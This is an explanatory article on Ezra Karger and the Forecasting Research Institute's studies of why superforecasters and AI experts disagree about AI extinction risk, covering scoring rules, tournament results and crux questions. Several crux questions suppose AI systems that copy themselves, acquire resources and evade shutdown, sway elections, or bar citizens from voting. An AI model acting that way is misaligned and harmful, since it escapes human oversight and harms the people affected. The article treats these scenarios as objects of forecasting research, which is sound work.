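# Ezra Karger on why superforecasters and experts disagree about AI risk

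## The 2022 tournament and the gap it found

Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where he studies how government policies affect children and households. He is also research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which he runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He first took part in Tetlock's research as a volunteer subject and did well enough to count as a superforecaster. In 2022 he helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%. That difference led to several of FRI's later projects.

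A superforecaster is a person with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions. Tetlock and his colleagues identified the first superforecasters in tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency, where volunteers estimated the odds of events such as a foreign election result or a move in the price of gold. In the XPT, a domain expert is a participant who works on the risk being forecast, whether at a university, a company or a think tank.

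In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a podcast interview, Karger gives the case for listening to each group. Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy. But if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it, a record on ordinary geopolitical questions may be a poor guide to accuracy on AI, and the experts deserve more weight. He thinks both groups' estimates could be too high, or both too low, so the truth may not lie between them.

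Karger and Tetlock applied for the grant in the summer of 2021. Covid had drawn attention to catastrophic risk, and some people claimed to have predicted the pandemic. The estimates people usually cited came from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put 10% on an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) over roughly the next century. These were one person's estimates, and Karger could find no systematic survey that asked a large group of people the same questions about several risks. He took inflation surveys as his model. Economists have polled professional forecasters since the 1960s, so an argument about monetary policy can at least start from known expectations.

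### Four stages

The tournament ran online from June to October 2022. In the first stage, participants made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. In the second, they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. FRI then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and participants revised again. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words of argument.

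Everyone answered the questions about existential risk, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Karger says the team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction. In the XPT, an AI catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. AI extinction meant AI wiping out humanity or cutting the population below 5,000.

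Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. Those two figures appear to be swapped, because her own results table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, and other FRI posts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only about 30 of the experts worked on AI, so the AI comparison relies on a much smaller group of experts than the total suggests.

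The tournament offered three kinds of financial incentive. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute held money in escrow to reward accuracy once the answers were known. (Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later reported similar short-run accuracy among superforecasters and experts.) Questions about 2050 and 2100 needed a third kind of incentive.

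### Paying for answers that nobody can check

The short-run bonuses used a proper scoring rule: a payment or score that is best, in expectation, when a forecaster reports their true probability. The standard example is the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. By her own lights she expects a score of

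q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She cannot change the second term. The first vanishes only when p equals q, so honesty minimises her expected penalty.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that proper scoring rules reward truthful reports if every forecaster is paid according to score, but a contest for a single prize weakens that incentive. The Brier score also barely separates probabilities near zero. A forecaster who believes 3% and reports 0.38% adds only about 0.0007 to her expected penalty. Even if the outcome in 2100 were already known to the judge, the score would give her little incentive to report the difference at the center of the AI dispute.

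No such judge exists, and Karger doubts that a promise of $10 in 2100 would motivate anyone. A few months before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that feedback on accuracy arrives too slowly in this field for ordinary tournaments to produce usable forecasts. The substitute was reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting another group's forecast when the event cannot be checked in time.

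Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the theory. Divide skilled forecasters into two independent teams and pay each person more the closer she comes to the other team's median. If she expects the others to research the question properly and to land near the truth, her best guess about them is her best guess about the world. In their formal model each forecaster receives a noisy but unbiased signal of the true value θ. She cares somewhat about being right (with weight α) and earns a prize for being close to the average forecast of the others, f̄ (with weight π). Her best report is a weighted average of two expectations:

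f = [α·E(θ) + π·E(f̄)] / (α + π).

When everyone's signal is unbiased, the two expectations coincide and she reports what she believes.

An AI researcher might believe that the chance of extinction from AI is 3% but expect the superforecasters' median to be 0.4%. If she wants the prize, she should answer 0.4%, because the prize depends on how close she comes to that median. If she gives truth and the prize equal weight, the formula gives 1.7%. Neither answer reveals that she believes 3%. Reciprocal scoring therefore elicits beliefs about the world only from people who expect the reference group to be right.

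The 2021 paper anticipates this objection and replies that there is no reason to expect forecasters with strong track records to be biased. That reply is reasonable for forecasts of Covid deaths over the following year, but it assumes the point in dispute for AI extinction, because many of the concerned experts think the superforecasters' record does not carry over to AI.

The paper also addresses laziness. Three forecasters who must match each other to win could all answer "zero" to a question about pandemic deaths over the next century, and none of them would gain by changing their answer. To address this, the paper assumes that at least one participant always does the work and that the others know it, so they have to do the work too if they want to match her. Because forecasters might also collude, it recommends anonymous teams and monitoring.

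Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers would soon be known. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after removing those who failed attention checks, rushed, or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, about four weeks ahead, including Covid cases, temperatures, share prices and the price of oil. Every participant received $5. In the control arm (433 people), five participants drawn at random also received $100 bonuses. In the Brier arm (423), the bonuses went to the five most accurate forecasters. In the reciprocal arm (428), they went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters.

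On the main measure, the error of each person's median forecast, the Brier and reciprocal arms did about equally well. Their standardised scores were −0.53 and −0.52, against −0.34 for the control arm (more negative is better). The difference between the two incentivised arms could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40), but the reciprocal arm's lead over the control arm is unlikely to be (p = 0.001). The 17 superforecasters scored −0.87. On a second measure, which took in the whole range of each forecast, the Brier arm did slightly better than the reciprocal arm (−0.61 against −0.51).

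Predicting superforecasters' forecasts did about as much for accuracy as predicting the event. The result is encouraging but narrow. Superforecasters had already proved themselves on this kind of question, so participants had good reason to treat the panel's view as a stand-in for the truth. Also, only the top five in each arm could win anything, which weakened the incentive to report true beliefs that a proper scoring rule would normally give the Brier arm.

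In the XPT, participants gave three answers to each long-run question: their own belief, a prediction of what superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what experts would say. They could earn a reward only for the two predictions. FRI's posts sometimes call the long-run forecasts "incentivized", but Karger is clear that the headline figures are people's own beliefs, which were unincentivised. The distortion in the example above therefore doesn't affect the 3%, but participants also weren't paid for accuracy on either the 3% or the 0.38%.

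According to Hadshar, participants in both groups who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth by reciprocal score had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the superforecasters' overall figure, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters as a group scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups predicted experts about equally well, so reciprocal scores may reflect familiarity as much as judgement.

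### The gap in the AI forecasts

The medians at the end of the tournament, as Hadshar reports them, were these:

| | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Whether the two groups disagree more about extinction or catastrophe depends on whether their forecasts are compared by ratio or by difference. For extinction by 2100, the experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters', a difference of 2.6 percentage points. For catastrophe, the ratio is between five and six, but the difference is almost ten points. The choice of measure also matters when comparing dates. For extinction by 2030, the groups differ by a factor of 200 but by only two hundredths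 of a percentage point. For extinction by 2100, the ratio is much smaller, but the difference in points is more than a hundred times larger.

Karger doesn't pick one measure, because the right one depends on how the forecast will be used. Someone calculating the expected loss from extinction should look at the ratio, since an eightfold difference in probability makes an eightfold difference in the result. Someone who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe under 5%, for example, needs the absolute levels, because the superforecasters think the risk is already below that and the experts think it must fall by more than half. He advises anyone using these forecasts to run the calculation with both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, since a conclusion that changes between them is uncertain.

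The experts and superforecasters gave almost identical probabilities, around 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. Karger takes this as evidence that experts don't inflate all small probabilities alike, though it is also the one risk for which both groups could look up a base rate. For nuclear extinction, the experts gave 0.5% and the superforecasters 0.07%. The median forecasts for extinction from any cause by 2100 were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. These last two figures cover all risks together, though they are sometimes reported as the AI result, including at one point in Karger's own interview.

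The groups' different forecasts did not always lead to different priorities. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only on a closing-survey question about how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

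A reader commenting on FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed to Samotsvety, another forecasting group with a good record. Thirteen of its members had put 25% on a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The questions differ, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, and 13 people is a small sample. But the gap between 25% and the superforecasters' 2.13% is large enough to suggest that forecasting skill alone does not lead to low estimates of AI risk.

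### Four months of argument

FRI had designed the tournament around persuasion and hoped the groups would converge. In the first stage, before any discussion, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger rounds both ratios to ten.

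He gives the movement little weight. The change is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts are independent, and they aren't, because the participants had argued in teams for months. News about AI during the tournament, including more attention to AI safety, could also have lowered the experts' estimates without any influence from the superforecasters. The groups hardly moved on most other questions. The peer-reviewed paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), concludes that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts, and that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried other people were.

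Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he had hoped for more. He described exchanges in which an expert cited Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that it was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and neither made any further progress. In other exchanges, one person pointed out a forgotten fact and the other updated immediately.

### Objections to the sample and the debate

Karger accepts much of the criticism. The experts were volunteers. FRI wrote to laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. It received about 500 applications, which analysts sorted by publications and work history. Karger calls this a convenience sample and says nobody should read it as the view of experts in general. He would rather have started from a defined list, as the AI Impacts surveys do with people who have published computer science papers, but he notes that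 the experts' forecasts resemble those in earlier expert surveys. He also thinks self-selection worked in both directions. The most alarmed experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend months forecasting them, while three superforecasters told him they would not join because they thought the risks negligible.

A more pointed version of this complaint concerns the experts' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated extinction from AI as a priority. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted the full report's finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger concedes that his experts were closer to the movement, and probably younger, than the people most readers picture as experts,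 but he still sees reasons to want their forecasts. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from differences between their communities rather than between knowledge of AI and knowledge of forecasting, and the headline medians cannot separate these explanations.

Experts also dropped out at a higher rate than superforecasters, 51% against 19%. Karger calls this a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds but a small one for the final medians, because those who stayed moved little and he thinks those who left would have moved little too. His claim about those who left is a guess, since they were no longer there to ask. The AI experts' fall from 6% to 3% also gives some reason to doubt that dropout had little effect on the medians, because part of that fall could reflect who remained. FRI responded by replacing the four-month debate with a survey in its next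 expert study, on nuclear risk.

Finally, participants complained that the engagement was thin. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to set up calls, because long comment threads seemed a poor way to change anyone's mind on such a complicated subject. Karger read the discussions as they happened and agrees that the quality varied. Some were excellent, and some sounded to him like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He replies that critics can say the same of any study of busy people, and that the XPT engaged experts and superforecasters more than earlier work on these risks had. Still, he would ask fewer questions next time and structure the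 arguments more, which is close to what FRI did in its 2023 study of AI risk.

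## Karger's explanations and the 2023 study that tested them

Other tournament results help narrow down the causes of the gap. The groups' agreement on natural extinction suggests that the experts don't overstate every risk. The two groups also had fairly similar views on how fast AI would improve. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, while the superforecasters expected this by 2050.

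The groups disagreed about what such systems would do to the economy. AI experts gave about a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%. A key reason, in Karger's view, is that a person can expect very capable AI and still think regulation and slow adoption will keep growth gradual. In their written arguments, less worried participants similarly expected progress to slow, researchers to get AI systems to share human values, and people to hold back the riskiest systems.

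People who worried about one risk also tended to worry about the others. Karger suggests that they share an underlying belief about how fragile the world is. But the pattern could also arise from a belief specific to AI, that it will make engineered pandemics and nuclear war more likely. He concedes that the tournament cannot separate real links between the risks from general optimism or pessimism.

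FRI also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their short-run forecasts hardly differed. Karger says this is because the start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so two people could agree about the next two years of AI even if they disagree completely about the next fifty.

### Very small probabilities

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he has a more basic worry about the numbers. FRI asked several hundred members of the public, recruited online, about the same risks. Their median estimates were 2% for AI extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, and both fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. FRI then showed the same people eight or ten rare events with known probabilities and asked again. The median for AI extinction dropped to one in 30 million, and for extinction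 from any cause to one in 15 million.

The change for AI is a factor of 600,000, whereas the experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of eight. Reference odds can improve a forecast, as Karger showed during the interview. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. When Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly one in 50,000. But when FRI removed the lowest odds from the list in a follow-up survey, several people picked the lowest number still on it. They may have meant "very unlikely" rather than a specific probability.

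At the time of the 2024 interview, FRI had not run the experiment on superforecasters or experts. The public's answers are more reason to doubt the level of both groups' forecasts than the difference between them, because both groups answered the same question in the same format. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, which might explain part of the gap. But the experts' forecast for natural extinction was as low as the superforecasters', though they could use a base rate for that question.

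### A search for confirming evidence

In their 2025 article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger and colleagues propose a psychological explanation for the failure to converge. Four months of argument should have moved ideal Bayesian reasoners, who revise their probabilities in line with the evidence. The lack of movement is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't be tested soon. In support, the article reports that the most worried participants overestimated other people's worry and made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run.

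Both findings are consistent with the explanation, but also with rival explanations. Someone who has good reasons to expect dangerous AI in several decades would also make ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. People whose colleagues share their worries will overestimate how common those worries are, and many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism. Both findings also concern only the worried side, although the superforecasters faced no more risk of embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100.

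### The 2023 study

FRI examined the disagreement more closely in April and May 2023, in a project that Karger says Josh Rosenberg led. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They later published a journal article on the work, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* (2025).

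The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group had 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom FRI expected to give more than 10%. Most of the concerned group were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by the wider effective altruism community. Participants forecast the chance of AI causing an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

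Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The highest final estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the groups still did not overlap. FRI had picked these people because they disagreed, so the gap between their medians does not measure how far experts and superforecasters disagree in general.

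Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments. The lower forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the sceptics persuaded them. They also count slightly against the journal article's explanation, since people looking only for confirmation would not readily accept good news.

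Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about the disagreement: poor engagement, different short-run expectations, different long-run expectations, and different worldviews.

### Poor engagement

Critics of the XPT had suspected that the two sides never properly understood each other's arguments. In the 2023 study, the sceptics read essays making the case for concern and questioned AI risk specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's positions. In a closing survey, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists largely matched. The concerned group knew, for example, that the sceptics thought killing every human would be very hard and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical.

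Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the engagement hypothesis in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because FRI had no comparison group that engaged less and never directly asked participants whether the other side understood them. Some participants volunteered that it didn't. Karger goes further and rejects the hypothesis, though he invites readers to judge the exchanges for themselves. He asks whether critics believe that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 did not. He is right that nothing in the study suggests it would have, but nobody has tried 1,000 hours.

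### Short-run expectations and the value of a crux

Karger was saddest to give up the second hypothesis, that the groups disagreed about AI in 2100 because they expected different things by 2030. If it had been true, events would soon have shown who was right. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of AI risk. FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants gave the probability of each event and their estimate of AI risk if it happened, and FRI calculated what their estimate should be if it did not.

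The value of information of a crux is how much a forecaster expects its answer to change her estimate. Suppose her current estimate of the risk is r, and she gives the crux event a probability c. Her estimate would become r₁ if the event happened and r₀ if it did not. In percentage points, the expected change is

V = c·|r₁ − r| + (1 − c)·|r₀ − r|.

Her forecasts are consistent only if r equals c·r₁ + (1 − c)·r₀. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version of V because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, but percentage points are easier to follow.

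One of the strongest cruxes concerned METR, an organisation formerly called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Would METR or a similar body conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown? The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and said it would raise her estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, her estimate must fall to about 0.091% if no such finding appears. The expected change is therefore

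0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.009 ≈ 0.02 percentage points.

The finding would raise her estimate tenfold, but she thinks it so unlikely that its expected effect is almost zero. A concerned participant with the pseudonym Yael began with an estimate of 22.9% and gave the finding a 31.5% chance. Her estimate would rise to 30.5% if the finding occurred and fall to 19.4% if it didn't, so her expected change, up or down, is about 4.8 points.

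FRI also estimated how much each crux would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. It paired Yael with Blake, a sceptic at 0.2% who would barely move either way. If METR reported the dangerous abilities, their disagreement would grow to about 30 points. If it did not, the disagreement would shrink to about 19. FRI took a compromise between their two forecasts of the finding, about 22%, and used it to weight these outcomes. The expected gap falls by about one point from its original 22.7. (On the study's logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5%, or 1.2 points.)

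Yael cannot expect her own estimate to fall on average, because the two possible estimates, weighted by her own odds, average to her current 22.9%. The gap narrows only because the compromise odds of the alarming result are lower than hers. The expected reduction is small, but the actual one could be large if events turn out in a way that one side thinks unlikely. Still, this was the best crux for narrowing the gap, and it was expected to leave more than nine-tenths of the disagreement in place.

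The table gives the three most informative cruxes for each group among questions due to resolve by 2030. Each figure is a median across participants, so the figures in a row may not be consistent for any one person.

| Group | Event by 2030 | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
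| Sceptical | Top superforecasters give over 90% to a technology able to cause human extinction existing by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| Sceptical | AI autonomously and intentionally changes or heavily influences a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of AI risk | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Concerned | At least two major powers fight a declared war for a year or more | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
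| Concerned | METR or a similar body finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 23% |

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. The median sceptic would not change their own estimate at all if alignment researchers halved theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants probably saw a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that persuasive new evidence had appeared, and were not simply promising to defer to their peers. Several popular topics had no value for the median person in either group, including whether US growth would average 4% a year and whether the US government would require tests before AI systems are released.

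The method has weaknesses that could make short-run evidence look less useful than it is. FRI asked about cruxes one at a time, because 30 yes-or-no questions have about a billion combinations. Several surprises in the same direction might change people's estimates much more than any one of them. The results also depend on people predicting their own reactions, and Karger knows of no good data on how well they can do that. Concerned participants mostly expected policy changes to have little effect on their estimates, yet three lowered their estimates during the study because of policy news. Time spent on a question also mattered. Concerned participants took about ten minutes to consider two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people, and their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe given those incidents was 37%. After about an hour with a similar question, it was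 17%.

### Long-run expectations

The groups agreed more about the distant future than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. FRI also asked how likely AI was to cause at least one of three bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human wellbeing to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

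The difference lay mostly in the timing:

| Period | Sceptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

Karger concludes that both groups take AI risk seriously but disagree about when it will arrive. In the same survey, the concerned group's median estimate for the year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics explained the long delay by arguing that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software. They also saw a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, because of cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

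The two groups gave similar totals over 1,000 years but disagreed about what would go wrong. The concerned group's median for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. For a large fall in wellbeing through human misuse of AI, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% against 2%. The groups also differed on AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, with medians of 32% and 1%, so the gap before 2100 can't be explained by sceptics expecting some people to survive. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study questioned the 2045 and 2450 dates, because it was unclear to them whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people took advice from AI systems that faithfully served their interests, or gradually turned themselves into artificial intelligences.

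The study also complicates Karger's emphasis on economic growth. The concerned group's median probability that world growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. But across the two groups, ten people said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as evidence of AI powerful enough to be dangerous. On FRI's measure, learning whether such growth had occurred would be expected to widen the gap between the groups. Their different growth forecasts may therefore reflect the same underlying disagreement as their risk forecasts, rather than cause it.

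### Worldviews

The fourth hypothesis is that the groups reason differently about the world in general. Sceptics usually started from the view that the world changes slowly, and thought humanity would die out only after a long series of unlikely failures. Concerned participants pointed to the many large animals that disappeared after humans arrived, and thought many things would have to go right for people to survive alongside a more capable species.

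The starting point can greatly change the estimate. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance given the ones before it. The risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Now suppose survival requires five things to go right, each with a 95% chance given the ones before it. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These results are close to the two groups' initial medians, although neither calculation uses an extreme probability for any single step.

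Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this hypothesis is much harder to test with data. The evidence for it comes mainly from FRI's reading of the discussions, along with the XPT finding that people who worry more about one risk tend to worry more about others. The study did not measure participants' views on subjects unrelated to AI. Karger would like to ask, for example, how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If people's answers predicted their AI forecasts, that would be better evidence of a general difference in outlook. For now, "worldview" is partly a name for whatever the other hypotheses leave unexplained.

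### Whom to trust

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he already held fairly strong views about these risks and that the XPT did not change them much. He is reluctant to choose between the groups or to settle on a figure halfway between them, partly because there is very little research on how accurately people forecast rare events. If each event in a set has a one-in-a-billion chance, almost certainly none will happen, and it will be hard to tell whether a forecaster who said 1% did worse than one who said one in a million.

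Karger wants people to test their conclusions with both groups' figures, because the choice of figures can greatly change the result. The researcher Matt Clancy found this when he used XPT forecasts to study whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the dangers of new technology. A conclusion should hold with both groups' figures at a minimum, since the truth may lie outside their range. Karger suggests allowing for still more uncertainty because the way a question is asked can change the forecast.

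Karger thinks the two groups might agree on policies, such as making AI developers liable for harm, even if their probabilities remain far apart. One sceptic in the 2023 study wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

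## Short-run questions as evidence, 2024 to 2025

Participants in the 2023 study expected even its best crux to close only a small part of the gap by 2030. Either short-run events are poor evidence about 2100, or FRI had not yet found the right events to ask about. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a more systematic way to find such events. Karger co-wrote the paper and conducted three of its interviews.

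### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a branching diagram of events that may or may not happen before a final outcome, in this case extinction caused by AI by 2100. Each branch shows the probability of an event, and each path ends with the probability of extinction if events follow that path.

The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. They then named an event, typically by 2030, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate a lot. They also said what their new estimate would be if it happened. The interviewer usually repeated the exercise for 2050 and 2070, looking for stronger warning signs along the same path. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

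Few of these ideas were precise enough to forecast, so FRI staff rewrote them as 75 questions with exact conditions. One question, which the team called an "administrative disempowerment warning shot", is whether AI systems will shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems in any country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

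Eight superforecasters from the 2023 study spent about a minute on each question. FRI used their answers, and colleagues' guesses about what concerned experts would say, to choose 11 questions for closer study, and later added two more. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each. Eleven concerned experts, who had less time, answered a random handful.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, expressed as a share of the most a forecaster could possibly learn. As before, r is her current estimate of the risk, c the chance she gives the event, and r₁ and r₀ her estimates if it does or does not happen. The score is

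[c·D(r₁, r) + (1 − c)·D(r₀, r)] / H(r),

where D(x, r) = x ln(x/r) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − r)) measures how far a new estimate x is from the old one, and H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r) measures her total uncertainty about extinction. A score of 0% means that the answer would teach her nothing, and 100% means that it would settle the matter.

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and gave the administrative event a 0.5% chance. This forecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if the event happened, which implies lowering it to about 0.05% if it did not. The question scores 25%, which is very high for such an unlikely event, because half of the forecaster's original 0.1% came from futures in which the event happens. The average score across all eight superforecasters was 3.55%, the highest for any question due by 2030. Without this forecaster, the average would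 have been about 0.5%.

The superforecasters also considered combinations of events. In one combination, a panel of experts concludes by 2030 that pathogens able to cause human extinction will soon be feasible at fairly low cost. By 2050, AI systems have also killed more than a million people without any human intending it, and the world's response has done little to prevent a repeat. The seven superforecasters who answered gave this pair of events a 2.82% chance. If both happened, their average estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%, twice the figure that AI experts gave in the XPT. If neither happened, the estimate would fall by about half.

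So the sceptics could describe a future that would make them as worried as the experts, but they thought it improbable. The estimates on that branch are fragile, though. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction was only 0.25% in July 2023, and by the time they considered the combinations in early 2024, two of them had raised their own estimates, one from 1% to 4.2%.

### Better questions, but small updates

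McCaslin and colleagues compared their 13 questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among superforecasters, nine of the 13 scored higher for informativeness than all ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Popular questions about AI-made films and chess scored almost zero.

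The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. FRI had already filtered its own questions, partly by using quick ratings from the same superforecasters, whereas it chose the questions from forecasting sites for their popularity. People on those sites also have no particular reason to pick questions that bear on extinction. The ninefold difference is also between small numbers. The best question due by 2030 would resolve less than 4% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, even with the one extreme answer included.

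The concerned experts expected to learn even less by 2030. Their questions for that date had an average score of 0.63%, compared with 5.9% for questions due between 2050 and 2070. The administrative event was again the most informative for 2030. The experts gave it a 37% chance and said on average that it would multiply their estimate by 1.9, from 17% to about 32%. But their highest score, 14.7%, was for the possibility that by 2070 no AI system would be both generally capable and, by the available tests, aligned with human values. The superforecasters said the same outcome would slightly lower their estimate of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that no AI that powerful existed.

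Only four to six experts answered each question. All the experts in the survey were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so the study can't separate the effects of expertise from the effects of being worried. Neither side thought that events before 2030 would change its mind much, which is a reason to expect little from the first round of XPT results.

### The first scored forecasts

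Karger also expected little from the short-run questions. In September 2024 he told Rodriguez and Harris that the results would probably be "muddled", with superforecasters ahead on some questions and experts on others. He thought the experts might do better on AI, where things were moving faster. One of his examples was the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024. Superforecasters had forecast $35 million and experts $65 million, and he expected both figures to be too low. He said it was "completely wishful thinking" to hope to learn after two years who was right about the long run.

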